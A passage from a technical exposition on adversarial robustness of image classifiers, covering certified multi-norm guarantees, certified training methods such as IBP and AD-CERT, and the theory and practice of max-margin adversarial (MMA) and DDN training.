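The formula holds for $1 < p < \infty$ and $\epsilon_\infty < \epsilon_1 < d\,\epsilon_\infty$. If $\epsilon_1 = 1$ and $\epsilon_\infty = 0.1$, each entry of a hyperplane's normal vector is capped at 1 and the entries total 10. The closest hyperplane therefore has a normal vector with ten entries of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its L2 distance is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.316$.

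| Set with a constant decision | Guaranteed L2 radius | A closest point on its boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Union of the two balls | 0.105 | one pixel changed by 0.1, the other 783 by about 0.00115 each |
| Convex hull | 0.316 | ten pixels changed by 0.1 each |

In L2, the hull's radius is approximately $\sqrt{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty}$, regardless of the number of pixels. The union's radius shrinks towards $\epsilon_\infty$ as the number of pixels grows. The ratio of the hull's radius to the union's is greatest when $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ equals $\sqrt{d}$, where it is about 3.8 for MNIST and 5.3 for CIFAR-10.

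A ReLU network is affine only inside a linear region, so the argument must also cover the hyperplanes that bound the region. Let $\rho_1$ be the smaller of $d_B$ and $d_D$ in L1, and $\rho_\infty$ the smaller of the two in L-infinity. No region hyperplane or local decision hyperplane cuts either ball of these radii, so none cuts their convex hull. The network is therefore affine throughout the hull, and its decision does not change there. Substituting $\rho_1$ and $\rho_\infty$ into the formula gives a guaranteed margin in every intermediate norm.

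This reasoning fails when the balls extend over several linear regions. A verifier such as MIP may certify both balls, but the network's slope can change in the space between them, so only the weaker guarantee for the union follows.

MMR-Universal adds the MMR penalty for L1 to the penalty for L-infinity, each with its own weight and threshold. It has no separate L2 term and, unlike the best MMR networks, uses no adversarial examples. Croce and Hein trained the same small CNN on four datasets and measured the robust error against an attacker who may use any perturbation inside the L1, L2 or L-infinity ball. They certified each ball separately with Wong and Kolter's verifier, and also used MIP for L-infinity. The errors in the table are percentages.

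| Dataset | Radii in L1, L2 and L-infinity | Clean error | Robust error | Lowest upper limit of any other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.04 | 12.4–20.8 | 99.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 18.57 | 43.5–52.9 | 86.8 |
| Traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 15.98 | 51.6–52.4 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 46.96 | 63.8–64.6 | 98.0 |

The other methods include training for a single norm with Wong and Kolter's bound or MMR, and adversarial training against all three norms. Only MMR-Universal gave a useful guarantee on every dataset. The radii make the task hard, since on plain networks an L1 attack found no adversarial examples inside the L-infinity ball, and an L-infinity attack found none inside the L1 ball.

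The wider guarantee comes with considerably higher error. On CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal misclassified 47.0% of clean images, against 35.4% for MMR with adversarial training in L-infinity. Its robust error in L-infinity alone was 63.8%, against at most 54.2% for the latter. A network trained adversarially against all three norms also had a clean error of 35.4%, and the attacks succeeded on 57.1% of the images. That network may be more robust than the MMR-Universal one, but the verifiers could prove nothing about it for the three balls together.

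### Certified training in 2026

The MMR experiments used very small networks. Researchers still test verifiers on networks of this size. One of the MNIST networks in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) has 166,406 trainable parameters and the same layout as the MMR one. But training methods have changed, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a good deal.

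Most current methods build on interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each activation with an interval of centre $\mu$ and radius $r$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns these into $W\mu + b$ and $|W|r$, and a ReLU applies to both ends of the interval. IBP is very fast but ignores every dependence between units. In the example with margin $0.4 + 2h_1 - h_2$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each range from 0 to 1, so IBP gives a worst case of −0.6. Wong and Kolter's relaxation gives −0.1, and the true minimum is 0.4.

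Loose bounds are nevertheless better for training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite work by Jovanović and colleagues that attributes this to the discontinuities that tighter relaxations bring into the objective. Training on IBP bounds alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, so newer methods combine it with adversarial training. A method called MTL-IBP uses the loss

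$$(1 - \alpha) \, L_{\mathrm{PGD}} + \alpha \, L_{\mathrm{IBP}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{PGD}}$ is the loss at an adversarial example, $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. MMR with adversarial training followed a similar plan, with a geometric penalty in place of the IBP term. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, lists it among the earlier methods that add geometric regularisers to adversarial training.

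Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the new network learns to reproduce the teacher's internal features. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, it learns to match its output probabilities on adversarial inputs to the teacher's on the clean inputs. Both methods keep an IBP term so that the network remains verifiable. The table compares accuracies, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. The accuracies for the two older methods are 100 minus the errors that Croce and colleagues reported.

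| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMR and adversarial training | 64.6 | 45.8 |
| Wong and Kolter | 61.1 | 52.0 |
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.6 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 |

AD-CERT's certified accuracy is about 19 percentage points higher than MMR's, and its clean accuracy is higher too. Some of this gap comes from the network and the verification rather than the loss function. The newer methods train a larger network, a seven-layer CNN, and newer verifiers split unstable units into cases and use fast relaxations to discard most of those cases. De Palma also allowed up to 600 seconds per image, five times the limit in the MMR tests. No one in these comparisons trained the larger network with MMR and checked it with a modern verifier, so the loss function's share of the gap is unknown.

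Small differences near the top of the table mean little. CC-Dist certified an average of 64.43% over six runs (95% confidence interval ±0.24 points), but only 59.8% when Melis and colleagues ran it in their own set-up. They concede that more tuning might narrow its gap to AD-CERT. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that evaluates certified training methods under equal conditions, found that the claimed advantage of recent algorithms drops significantly when older ones are properly tuned. It also found that certified models have sparser activations, which is consistent with the stable units and sparse filters of the MMR networks.

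Networks trained only with adversarial training are still almost impossible to certify, and making a network certifiable still reduces its accuracy and attack resistance somewhat. De Palma's teacher for CIFAR-10 withstood AutoAttack on 73.3% of the test images, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500. The student withstood AutoAttack on 70.7% of the test images, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500.

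Certified accuracy remains low at larger radii and on more difficult images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT certifies 35.8% of the images. SortNet, an architecture whose outputs cannot change faster than its input in L-infinity, reaches 40.4%, although it does worse than AD-CERT at 2/255. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist has a clean accuracy of 28.6% and certifies 14.1% at a radius of only 1/255. De Palma notes that this kind of verification is too slow to check each input in a real-time system.

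## Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training

MMR needs the input gradient of every hidden unit, and Croce and colleagues trained only small networks with it. MMA does not need these gradients, but it gives no certificate. For each training example, it runs an attack that looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then lowers the loss at that point. Ding and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this increases the example's margin. The attack is approximate, so the method depends on how close the attack gets to the nearest boundary point.

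### The objective

Write $d_\theta(x,y)$ for the input margin of an example when the network has weights $\theta$. The MMA objective is

$$\min_\theta \left\{ \sum_{i \in S^+} \max\left(0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\right) + \beta \sum_{j \in S^-} \mathrm{CE}(f(x_j), y_j) \right\},$$

where $S^+$ is the set of training examples that the network currently classifies correctly, $S^-$ is the set that it gets wrong, and $\beta$ balances the two sums. A correctly classified example contributes the distance by which its margin falls short of the ceiling $d_{\max}$, and nothing once its margin reaches the ceiling.

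Misclassified examples need a separate term because their margin is zero, since the network is already wrong without any change to the input. A small change in the weights usually leaves the margin at zero, so it gives no gradient. MMR solves this with a signed distance that becomes negative for misclassified examples. MMA instead trains on their ordinary cross-entropy until the network classifies them correctly.

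The user still has to choose $d_{\max}$, the distance at which MMA stops enlarging a margin. Fixed-radius training uses its radius to set the size of the training perturbations, whereas MMA uses each example's own margin. Ding and colleagues therefore usually set $d_{\max}$ higher than a typical training radius. For CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, where 8/255 is a common radius, they tried 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255.

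### Average margin and minimum margin

If the network classifies every example correctly and no margin reaches the ceiling, minimising the objective is the same as maximising the average margin. A hard-margin support vector machine instead maximises the smallest margin in the training set:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i d_\theta(x_i,y_i) \quad \text{(MMA)}, \qquad \max_\theta \min_i d_\theta(x_i,y_i) \quad \text{(hard-margin SVM)}.$$

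The two can lead to very different boundaries. Suppose the inputs are numbers, one class has a single example at 0, and the other has examples at 2, 3 and 4. The classifier is a threshold $t$ between 0 and 2, so the margins are $t$, $2-t$, $3-t$ and $4-t$.

| Threshold | Margins | Smallest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.1, 1.9, 2.9, 3.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

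The SVM puts the threshold at 1. The average margin keeps rising as the threshold approaches 0, because this shift increases the margins of three examples and reduces the margin of only one.

The ceiling can prevent this. With $d_{\max} = 1$, only a threshold of 1 makes every hinge term zero, so MMA gives the same threshold as the SVM. With $d_{\max} = 3$, the hinge terms add up to 5 at a threshold of 1 and to 4.1 at a threshold of 0.1, so the objective again favours shrinking the lone example's margin to enlarge the others. If the threshold passes 0, the network misclassifies the lone example and its cross-entropy enters the objective.

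The hinge gives the same weight to every example whose margin is below the ceiling, so an extra 0.01 of margin counts as much for an example almost on the boundary as for one just below the ceiling. Xu and colleagues criticise MMA for this because it ignores how vulnerable each point is. Ding and colleagues note that their gradient result would also allow training on the smallest margin, but they left that to future work.

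### Why the gradient is hard to compute

Fixed-radius adversarial training also has an optimisation problem inside its training loop, but an easier one. The attack maximises the loss over a ball of radius $\epsilon$. Because the ball does not depend on the weights, Danskin's theorem, a standard result about the derivative of a maximum, justifies finding the worst perturbation, holding it fixed, and differentiating the loss there with respect to the weights.

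The margin is the minimum of $\|\delta\|$ over all perturbations $\delta$ that make the network wrong. The weights affect it only through the constraint, by determining which perturbations succeed. When the weights change, the decision boundary can move, and the shortest successful perturbation $\delta^*$ moves with it. The gradient of the margin must therefore account for how $\delta^*$ depends on the weights, because differentiating $\|\delta^*\|$ with $\delta^*$ held fixed would give zero for every network.

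### The gradient of the margin

Fix one correctly classified example and let $L(\delta,\theta) = -m(x+\delta,y)$ be the logit margin loss at the perturbed input. It is negative where the network is right and zero on the boundary. Ding and colleagues assume that $\delta^*$ is unique, and that the norm and $L$ both have continuous second derivatives near it. At $\delta^*$ the Lagrange conditions hold for some multiplier $\lambda$:

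$$\nabla_\delta \|\delta^*\| + \lambda \nabla_\delta L(\delta^*,\theta) = 0, \qquad L(\delta^*,\theta) = 0.$$

They also assume that the matrix of derivatives of these equations with respect to $\delta$ and $\lambda$ has full rank. In L2, this excludes a boundary that curves around $x$ exactly as tightly as the sphere through $\delta^*$. Then, by the implicit function theorem, $\delta^*$ and $\lambda$ are differentiable functions of the weights.

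The margin is $\|\delta^*(\theta)\|$, so by the chain rule and the first Lagrange condition,

$$\nabla_\theta d = \nabla_\delta \|\delta^*\| \, \frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta} = -\lambda \, \nabla_\delta L \, \frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta}.$$

The derivative of $\delta^*$ is awkward to compute, but it cancels. As the weights change, $\delta^*(\theta)$ stays on the boundary, so $L(\delta^*(\theta),\theta)$ stays at zero. Differentiating this identity gives

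$$\nabla_\theta L + \nabla_\delta L \, \frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta} = 0.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $\nabla_\theta d = \lambda \nabla_\theta L$.

The sign of $\lambda$ follows from the first Lagrange condition. Moving outward from $\delta^*$ increases both the norm and the loss, so their gradients point in the same direction, and the two terms can cancel only if $\lambda$ is negative. Taking the inner product of the condition with $\nabla_\delta L$ gives its value:

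$$\nabla_\theta d = -\frac{\left\langle \nabla_\delta \|\delta^*\|, \nabla_\delta L \right\rangle}{\|\nabla_\delta L\|_2^2} \, \nabla_\theta L.$$

Ding and colleagues omit the minus sign from the formula, both in the proposition and at the end of the proof, although their Lagrange condition requires it. The omission does not affect the algorithm. Their later statement that gradient descent on the loss increases the margin is correct only with the minus sign.

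A one-dimensional example confirms this. Let the loss after a shift $\delta \ge 0$ be $L = 2\delta - \theta$, with $\theta > 0$. The loss reaches zero at $\delta = \theta/2$, so the margin is $\theta/2$ and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $1/2$. In the formula, the derivative of the norm is 1, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\delta$ is 2, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $-1$. The fraction is $2/4 = 1/2$. The corrected formula gives $-\tfrac12 \cdot (-1) = \tfrac12$, and the printed one gives $-\tfrac12$.

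Xu and colleagues derive a simpler form of the same result. The gradient of a p-norm always has dual norm 1, so the first Lagrange condition implies $-\lambda = 1/\|\nabla_\delta L\|_q$, and

$$\nabla_\theta d = -\frac{1}{\|\nabla_\delta L(\delta^*,\theta)\|_q} \, \nabla_\theta L(\delta^*,\theta).$$

They prove it separately for L-infinity, which the proof by Ding and colleagues does not cover. The L-infinity norm is not differentiable where several coordinates tie for the largest change, as they normally do in a shortest L-infinity perturbation.

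Elsayed and colleagues also use the dual norm of a gradient in their first-order margin estimate, but they take the gradient at the clean input. MMA takes it at the boundary point, which makes the result exact however much the network curves between the two points.

Rescaling the logits does not change the margin, as the linear classifier from the first section shows. It had $w = (3,4)$, $b = -5$, $x = (3,4)$ and an L2 margin of 4, and the nearest boundary point was $(0.6, 0.8)$. The gradient of the margin with respect to $w$ is that point divided by $\|w\|_2 = 5$, or $(0.12, 0.16)$, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is $1/5$. Enlarging $w$ and $b$ in proportion therefore changes the margin at the rate $0.12 \cdot 3 + 0.16 \cdot 4 - 0.2 \cdot 5 = 0$. The rate is zero because the logit margin at a boundary point is zero at any scale.

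### ReLU networks and the limits of the theorem

ReLU networks do not have continuous second derivatives, so Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result for them: if $\delta^*$ is unique and some change of the weights reduces the loss at $\delta^*$, a small enough step in that direction increases the margin. The result gives no formula for the size of the increase.

The proof replaces the moving constraint with a fixed one. Let $r$ be the current margin and consider the largest loss in the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. This maximum is zero, and only $\delta^*$ attains it. The ball stays fixed as the weights change, so a version of Danskin's theorem applies, and the maximum falls at the same initial rate as the loss at $\delta^*$. After a small step, the loss is negative throughout the ball, including its surface. The network then classifies every point in the ball correctly, so the new margin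 must be larger than $r$.

This argument requires the nearest boundary point to be unique. Take a classifier on the number line that accepts inputs within distance 1 of $\theta$, so that $m(u) = 1 - |u - \theta|$. For an example at 0 with $\theta = 0$, the boundary points $-1$ and $1$ are equally close. Lowering the loss at 1 increases $\theta$, which shifts the accepted interval to the right. At $\theta = 0.1$ the left end is at $-0.9$, and the margin has dropped from 1 to 0.9. An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near tie limits the step size for the same reason.

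The theorem also assumes that the attack has found $\delta^*$ exactly, which no practical attack can guarantee. Xu and colleagues relax this assumption a little, since their formula remains valid at a locally closest boundary point, where it describes how fast that part of the boundary moves. They add that the globally closest point can jump to a distant part of the boundary during training.

Finally, the theorem covers one example at a time. A batch update sums the gradients of many examples, and a change that increases one margin may reduce another. In the threshold example, every shift that increases the margin of the example at 0 reduces the margins of the examples at 2, 3 and 4 by the same amount.

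### The soft logit margin loss

In practice, Ding and colleagues found the gradient of the logit margin loss unstable. The loss depends only on the true class and its strongest competitor, so the gradient jumps whenever a different class becomes the strongest competitor. They therefore replace the maximum with a smooth function of all the competing logits. This gives the soft logit margin (SLM) loss:

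$$L^{\mathrm{SLM}}(x,y) = \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{f_j(x)} - f_y(x).$$

The sum has $K-1$ positive terms, so it is at least as large as its largest term and at most $K-1$ times as large. Taking logarithms gives

$$L^{\mathrm{SLM}} - \log(K-1) \;\le\; -m(x,y) \;\le\; L^{\mathrm{SLM}}.$$

With two classes, the SLM loss equals the logit margin loss. With ten, it can be higher by up to $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. Because the SLM loss is never below the logit margin loss, any perturbation that changes the decision brings the SLM loss to zero or above. The length of the shortest perturbation that does this, the "SLM-margin", is therefore a lower bound on the true margin, and it is the quantity that MMA enlarges.

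The gap is largest when all the competitors have equal scores. Suppose the true class scores 3 and nine others score 1 each. The logit margin is 2, but the SLM loss is $\log 9 + 1 - 3 \approx 0.2$, so the input is already beyond the soft boundary. Doubling all the logits changes the SLM loss to $\log 9 + 2 - 6 \approx -1.8$, which moves the input back to the correct side of the soft boundary without moving the real one. With more than two classes, the soft loss therefore restores some of the incentive to scale up the logits, until the two boundaries nearly coincide.

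### The link to cross-entropy

The weight update uses ordinary cross-entropy instead of the SLM loss. The two are closely related, since

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\left(1 + e^{L^{\mathrm{SLM}}}\right).$$

The gradient of cross-entropy is therefore the gradient of the SLM loss multiplied by the total probability the network assigns to the wrong classes. This holds for gradients with respect to both the weights and the input, so the two losses have the same direction of steepest descent for any single example.

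On the soft boundary, the SLM loss is zero and the network assigns the true class a probability of exactly 1/2, so the multiplier is 1/2 for every example. If the attack finds the soft boundary accurately, switching to cross-entropy halves all the gradients and does not change the examples' relative weights.

MMA does alter the balance in another way, because it omits the factor $1/\|\nabla_\delta L\|_q$ from the margin gradient. This only changes the step size for a single example, but in a batch it changes the direction of the total update. If the loss has slope 0.5 where one example's perturbation meets the boundary and slope 5 where another's does, the gradient of the average margin would multiply their loss gradients by 2 and 0.2, whereas MMA weights them equally.

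Xu and colleagues conclude that MMA does not properly follow the margin gradient. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) likewise describes its update as an approximation of how the margin changes. The objection is correct, but it concerns the balance between examples. The guarantee for a single example still holds because the factor that MMA omits is always positive.

### Finding the shortest successful perturbation

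Ding and colleagues look for $\delta^*$ with an attack they call adaptive norm PGD (AN-PGD). It has two stages:

1. Run PGD on the SLM loss within a starting radius, which gives a perturbation $\delta_1$.
2. Keep the direction of $\delta_1$ and use bisection to find the length at which the SLM loss is zero.

If $\delta_1$ already fools the network, the second stage searches lengths between zero and $\|\delta_1\|$. If not, it searches from $\|\delta_1\|$ to $1.05\,d_{\max}$, just far enough to determine whether the boundary lies beyond $d_{\max}$. Each bisection step evaluates the loss at the midpoint and keeps the half in which the loss changes sign. Ten steps shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024. The first stage uses 10 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so the bisection, which needs no gradients, adds relatively little computation.

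The second stage cannot correct a poor direction, and the direction depends on the starting radius. Suppose the loss at distance $r$ is $-1 + 2r$ in direction A and $-1 + r^2$ in direction B. The boundary, where the loss is zero, is at distance 0.5 in direction A and 1 in direction B.

| Starting radius | Loss in direction A | Loss in direction B | Length returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
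| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

PGD tends to follow the direction with the highest loss at the given radius, so a radius of 3 leads it to the wrong part of the boundary. MMA therefore stores the length found by each search and uses it as the starting radius for the same training example in the next epoch. In the table, a first search from radius 3 would store a length of 1, and the next search, starting from 1, would find the closer boundary at 0.5. A stored radius can become outdated as the weights change, but it is usually a better guess than one value for the whole dataset.

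### Why the length matters

The table below compares two possible weight updates for an example whose loss along the attack direction is initially $r - 1$. The training perturbation has length 2, twice the margin.

| | Loss at distance r | Loss at r = 2 | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | $r - 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Update 1 | $r - 1.3$ | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Update 2 | $0.5r - 0.3$ | 0.7 | 0.6 |

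Both updates reduce the training loss at distance 2 by the same amount, but the second brings the boundary closer. It flattens the loss, lowering it beyond distance 1.4 and raising it at all shorter distances. At the true boundary point, $r = 1$, the second update raises the loss from 0 to 0.2, so training there would not favour it. Bisection protects against this error by shortening a perturbation that goes too far. Ding and colleagues use the same distinction to analyse fixed-radius training, where the radius may be larger or smaller than an example's margin.

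Bisection does not help when the perturbation leads to a more distant part of the boundary. In the interval classifier with $\theta = 0.1$, the boundary points are at $-0.9$ and $1.1$. If the attack returns $1.1$, lowering the loss there increases $\theta$ further, which increases the distance the attack measured but reduces the true margin below $0.9$.

Overestimating the margin can also remove an example from margin training. If the search returns a perturbation longer than $d_{\max}$, MMA treats the example as safe, even though its true margin may be well below $d_{\max}$. The same happens when the search finds no successful perturbation, because MMA then treats the margin as very large.

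### The training loop and the clean-loss term

Each training step splits the batch into examples that the network gets right and examples that it gets wrong. AN-PGD runs on the first group and updates their stored radii. The loss then combines cross-entropy on the clean inputs with cross-entropy at the boundary points:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \sum_{\text{all}} \mathrm{CE}(\text{clean}) + \tfrac{2}{3} \left[ \sum_{\text{right, } \|\delta^*\| < d_{\max}} \mathrm{CE}(\text{at } x + \delta^*) + \sum_{\text{wrong}} \mathrm{CE}(\text{clean}) \right].$$

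This gives each example the following weights:

| Example | Clean input | Boundary point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misclassified | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, found margin below $d_{\max}$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Correct, found margin at or above $d_{\max}$ | 1/3 | 0 |

The hinge from the original objective now only determines whether the boundary point is included in the loss, and the fixed weights replace $\beta$. Ding and colleagues compared these weights, 1/3 clean and 2/3 boundary, with an equal split and with the reverse on CIFAR-10 in L-infinity. The original 1/3 clean weighting did best, and they used it in all the other experiments without retuning. To choose the final network, they measured the average margin on 5,000 held-out images with AN-PGD during training and kept the checkpoint with the largest value.

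Ding and colleagues later added clean loss on correctly classified examples to the objective, because training on boundary points alone produced networks whose loss barely changed around the inputs. To show this, they attacked 50 training and 50 test images from CIFAR-10 with PGD at a radius of 8/255, kept the failed attacks, and plotted the logit margin loss along the line from each original image to its perturbed version. Without the clean term, the curves were flatter than those of a network trained at a fixed radius of 8/255, and adding the term made most of them steeper.

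This is probably because training on boundary points alone does not encourage the network to be confident about the clean input. Cross-entropy on clean inputs lowers the loss at $x$ while the loss at the boundary stays at zero, so the loss has to rise more over the same distance, and the steeper slope gives PGD a clearer direction to follow. This matters more for MMA than for evaluation, because a weak attack during training finds perturbations that are too long, and the updates then move the wrong part of the boundary.

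Surprisingly, adding the clean term with $d_{\max} = 32/255$ lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 86.11% to 84.36%, while average robust accuracy rose by about one point. Ding and colleagues explain that the steeper loss strengthens the training attack, which shifts the emphasis from accuracy to robustness. The network without the clean term looked more robust under direct PGD than under attacks transferred from other models, which is consistent with a flat loss surface weakening PGD.

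The clean term does not fully protect against over-long perturbations. In the earlier example with a perturbation of length 2, and assuming two classes, the combined loss starts at 0.98. The good update lowers it to 0.82 and the harmful one to 0.92. The clean term favours the good update, but the harmful one still reduces the loss.

### Training with the DDN attack

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, developed a similar form of training at about the same time. It uses their decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack, which looks for the shortest L2 perturbation by adjusting direction and length together. The attack starts from the original image with a target length of 1 and repeats these steps:

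1. Take a step in the direction that raises the cross-entropy. The step size falls from 1 at the start to 0.01 in the last iteration.
2. Reduce the target length by 5% if the current image already fools the network, and increase it by 5% if not.
3. Rescale the perturbation to the target length and clip the pixels to their legal range.

After the last step, the attack returns the shortest successful perturbation it found. Once the direction settles, the length alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One increase and one decrease multiply the length by $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$, so the search slowly becomes finer.

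The Carlini–Wagner attack is much slower, partly because it must search for its constant $c$ separately for each image. Rony and colleagues found that the best value of $c$ for MNIST images varied from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$. On an ordinary MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner attack found perturbations with an average length of 1.40 after about 54,000 gradient computations. DDN reached an average of 1.46 after 100, so it is fast enough to use in training.

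DDN training minimises the cross-entropy at the perturbed image that the attack returns. If the perturbation is longer than a set maximum, the method shortens it to that length. The maximum was 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues note that DDN could replace AN-PGD inside MMA, but the two training methods treat some examples differently:

| Case | DDN training | MMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
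| Shortest perturbation exceeds the limit | Trains at the limit | Drops the boundary term |
| Attack finds no successful perturbation | Trains on the clean image | Drops the boundary term |
| Clean loss on correctly classified examples | No separate term | Weight 1/3 |

For example, if the limit is 2.4 and an image's margin is 3, DDN training keeps lowering the loss at distance 2.4, where the network already classifies the image correctly. MMA does not try to increase that margin and trains only on the clean image.

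Rony and colleagues say they aim to push the boundary away from each example, and they acknowledge that their method, DDN training, lacks the theoretical guarantees of Mądry and colleagues' min-max training. The margin-gradient result partly justifies the method by showing that training at the closest boundary point increases the margin. It does not cover perturbations that DDN training shortens to fit its length limit.

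In their tests, the DDN-trained MNIST network kept 87.2% accuracy against L2 changes of up to 1.5, compared with 67.3% for a network from Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, the figures were 67.6% and 56.1%. These gaps overstate the advantage of the training method, because Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks against L-infinity attacks. When Ding and colleagues compared the downloaded DDN networks with their own L2 networks, the DDN networks performed much like MMA networks with a relatively low $d_{\max}$. But the DDN networks were larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

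## Fixed-radius adversarial training compared with margin maximisation

MMA trains at the nearest boundary point it can find, while fixed-radius adversarial training uses the worst point within $\epsilon$, regardless of where the boundary is. The two agree when $\epsilon$ equals the example's margin. For other examples, Ding and colleagues proved that a fixed-radius update raises a bound on the margin. This doesn't guarantee a larger margin, because the bound can rise while the margin falls.

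### The theorem

Let $L(\delta,\theta)$ again be the logit margin loss at $x+\delta$, which is negative where the network is right and zero on the boundary. Write $\rho$ for the worst loss within the radius before the update, and $D_\theta(\rho)$ for the distance at which the loss first reaches that level:

$$\rho = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\delta,\theta_0), \qquad D_\theta(\rho) = \min_{L(\delta,\theta) \ge \rho} \|\delta\|.$$

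The margin of a correctly classified example is $D_\theta(0)$. By the theorem, if an update from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ lowers the worst loss within the radius, then $D_{\theta_1}(\rho) \ge D_{\theta_0}(\rho)$.

The proof is short. Before the update, some point in the ball has loss $\rho$, so $D_{\theta_0}(\rho) \le \epsilon$. After the update, the loss is below $\rho$ throughout the ball, so $D_{\theta_1}(\rho) > \epsilon$. The consequence for the margin depends on the sign of $\rho$:

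- If $\epsilon$ equals the margin, then $\rho = 0$ and $D_\theta(\rho)$ is the margin, so the margin increases.
- If $\epsilon$ is smaller than the margin, then $\rho$ is negative. The loss reaches $\rho$ before it reaches zero, so $D_\theta(\rho)$ is a lower bound on the margin.
- If $\epsilon$ is larger than the margin, then $\rho$ is at least zero, and $D_\theta(\rho)$ is an upper bound on the margin.

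In one dimension, suppose the loss at distance $r$ is $r - 2$, so the margin is 2. An update that lowers the loss by 0.5 everywhere raises the margin to 2.5. The bounds rise with it:

| Radius | Worst loss before | Distance to that level, before and after | Relation to the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 1 → 1.5 | Lower bound |
| 2 | 0 | 2 → 2.5 | Equal |
| 3 | 1 | 3 → 3.5 | Upper bound |

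### Raising a bound without raising the margin

Other updates satisfy the theorem's assumption but reduce the margin. Both updates in the next table start from the loss $r - 2$.

| | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss after the update | $r - 2.5$ up to $r = 1$, then $3(r-1) - 1.5$ | $0.5r - 0.75$ |
| Worst loss within the radius | −1 → −1.5 | 1 → 0.75 |
| Bound on the margin | lower: 1 → about 1.17 | upper: 3 → 3.5 |
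| Margin | 2 → 1.5 | 2 → 1.5 |

The update with the smaller radius lowers the loss inside the ball but makes it rise three times as fast outside, where training does not evaluate it. With the larger radius, the update flattens the loss, which is the same error that too long a perturbation can cause in MMA.

The damage is limited in the first case because the new margin must still be larger than $\epsilon$, but the second case has no such lower bound. For example, an update that made the loss 0.5 everywhere would halve the worst loss within radius 3 but make the network misclassify the clean input.

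The lower bound does not grow over repeated updates either. After the first update in the table, the worst loss within radius 1 is −1.5, and the loss first reaches that level at distance 1. The bound for the next update therefore starts at 1 again. The theorem guarantees only that the margin stays above $\epsilon$, regardless of the number of updates.

A real network may still gain more than this. If the loss rises by at most $s$ per unit of distance outside the ball, the margin is at least $\epsilon + |\rho|/s$. Lowering the worst loss increases $|\rho|$, but this raises the lower bound only if $|\rho|$ grows by a larger factor than $s$. The theorem does not limit $s$, so the bound can also fall. In the table, $|\rho|$ grows by a factor of 1.5 and $s$ by a factor of 3, so the bound falls from 2 to 1.5.

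When the radius $\epsilon$ is larger than the margin, training raises the margin above $\epsilon$ if it brings the worst loss within the radius below zero. The lasting problem is with examples for which training never reduces the loss that far.

### The effect of cross-entropy

Fixed-radius training normally minimises cross-entropy, whereas the theorem uses the logit margin loss. Ding and colleagues connect the two with the soft logit margin (SLM) loss, whose gradient on any one example has the same direction as that of cross-entropy. If $\epsilon$ is at most the SLM-margin, an update that lowers the worst SLM loss within radius $\epsilon$ raises a lower bound on the SLM-margin, and therefore on the true margin. The result does not cover a radius between the SLM-margin and the true margin.

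Within a batch, cross-entropy weights each example's soft logit margin (SLM) gradient by the total probability of the wrong classes, which is about 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 at SLM losses of −1, 0 and 1. Examples with margins well below $\epsilon$ therefore influence the update most, even though lowering their worst-case loss gives the weakest guarantee of a larger margin. MMA largely avoids this imbalance by training near the soft boundary.

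### Margins during training

Ding and colleagues tracked the L2 margins of 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images in two networks, one trained with PGD at a fixed radius of 2.5 (PGD-2.5) and the other with MMA and a ceiling $d_{\max}$ of 3.0 (MMA-3.0). After every epoch, they estimated each margin with a 1,000-step DDN attack.

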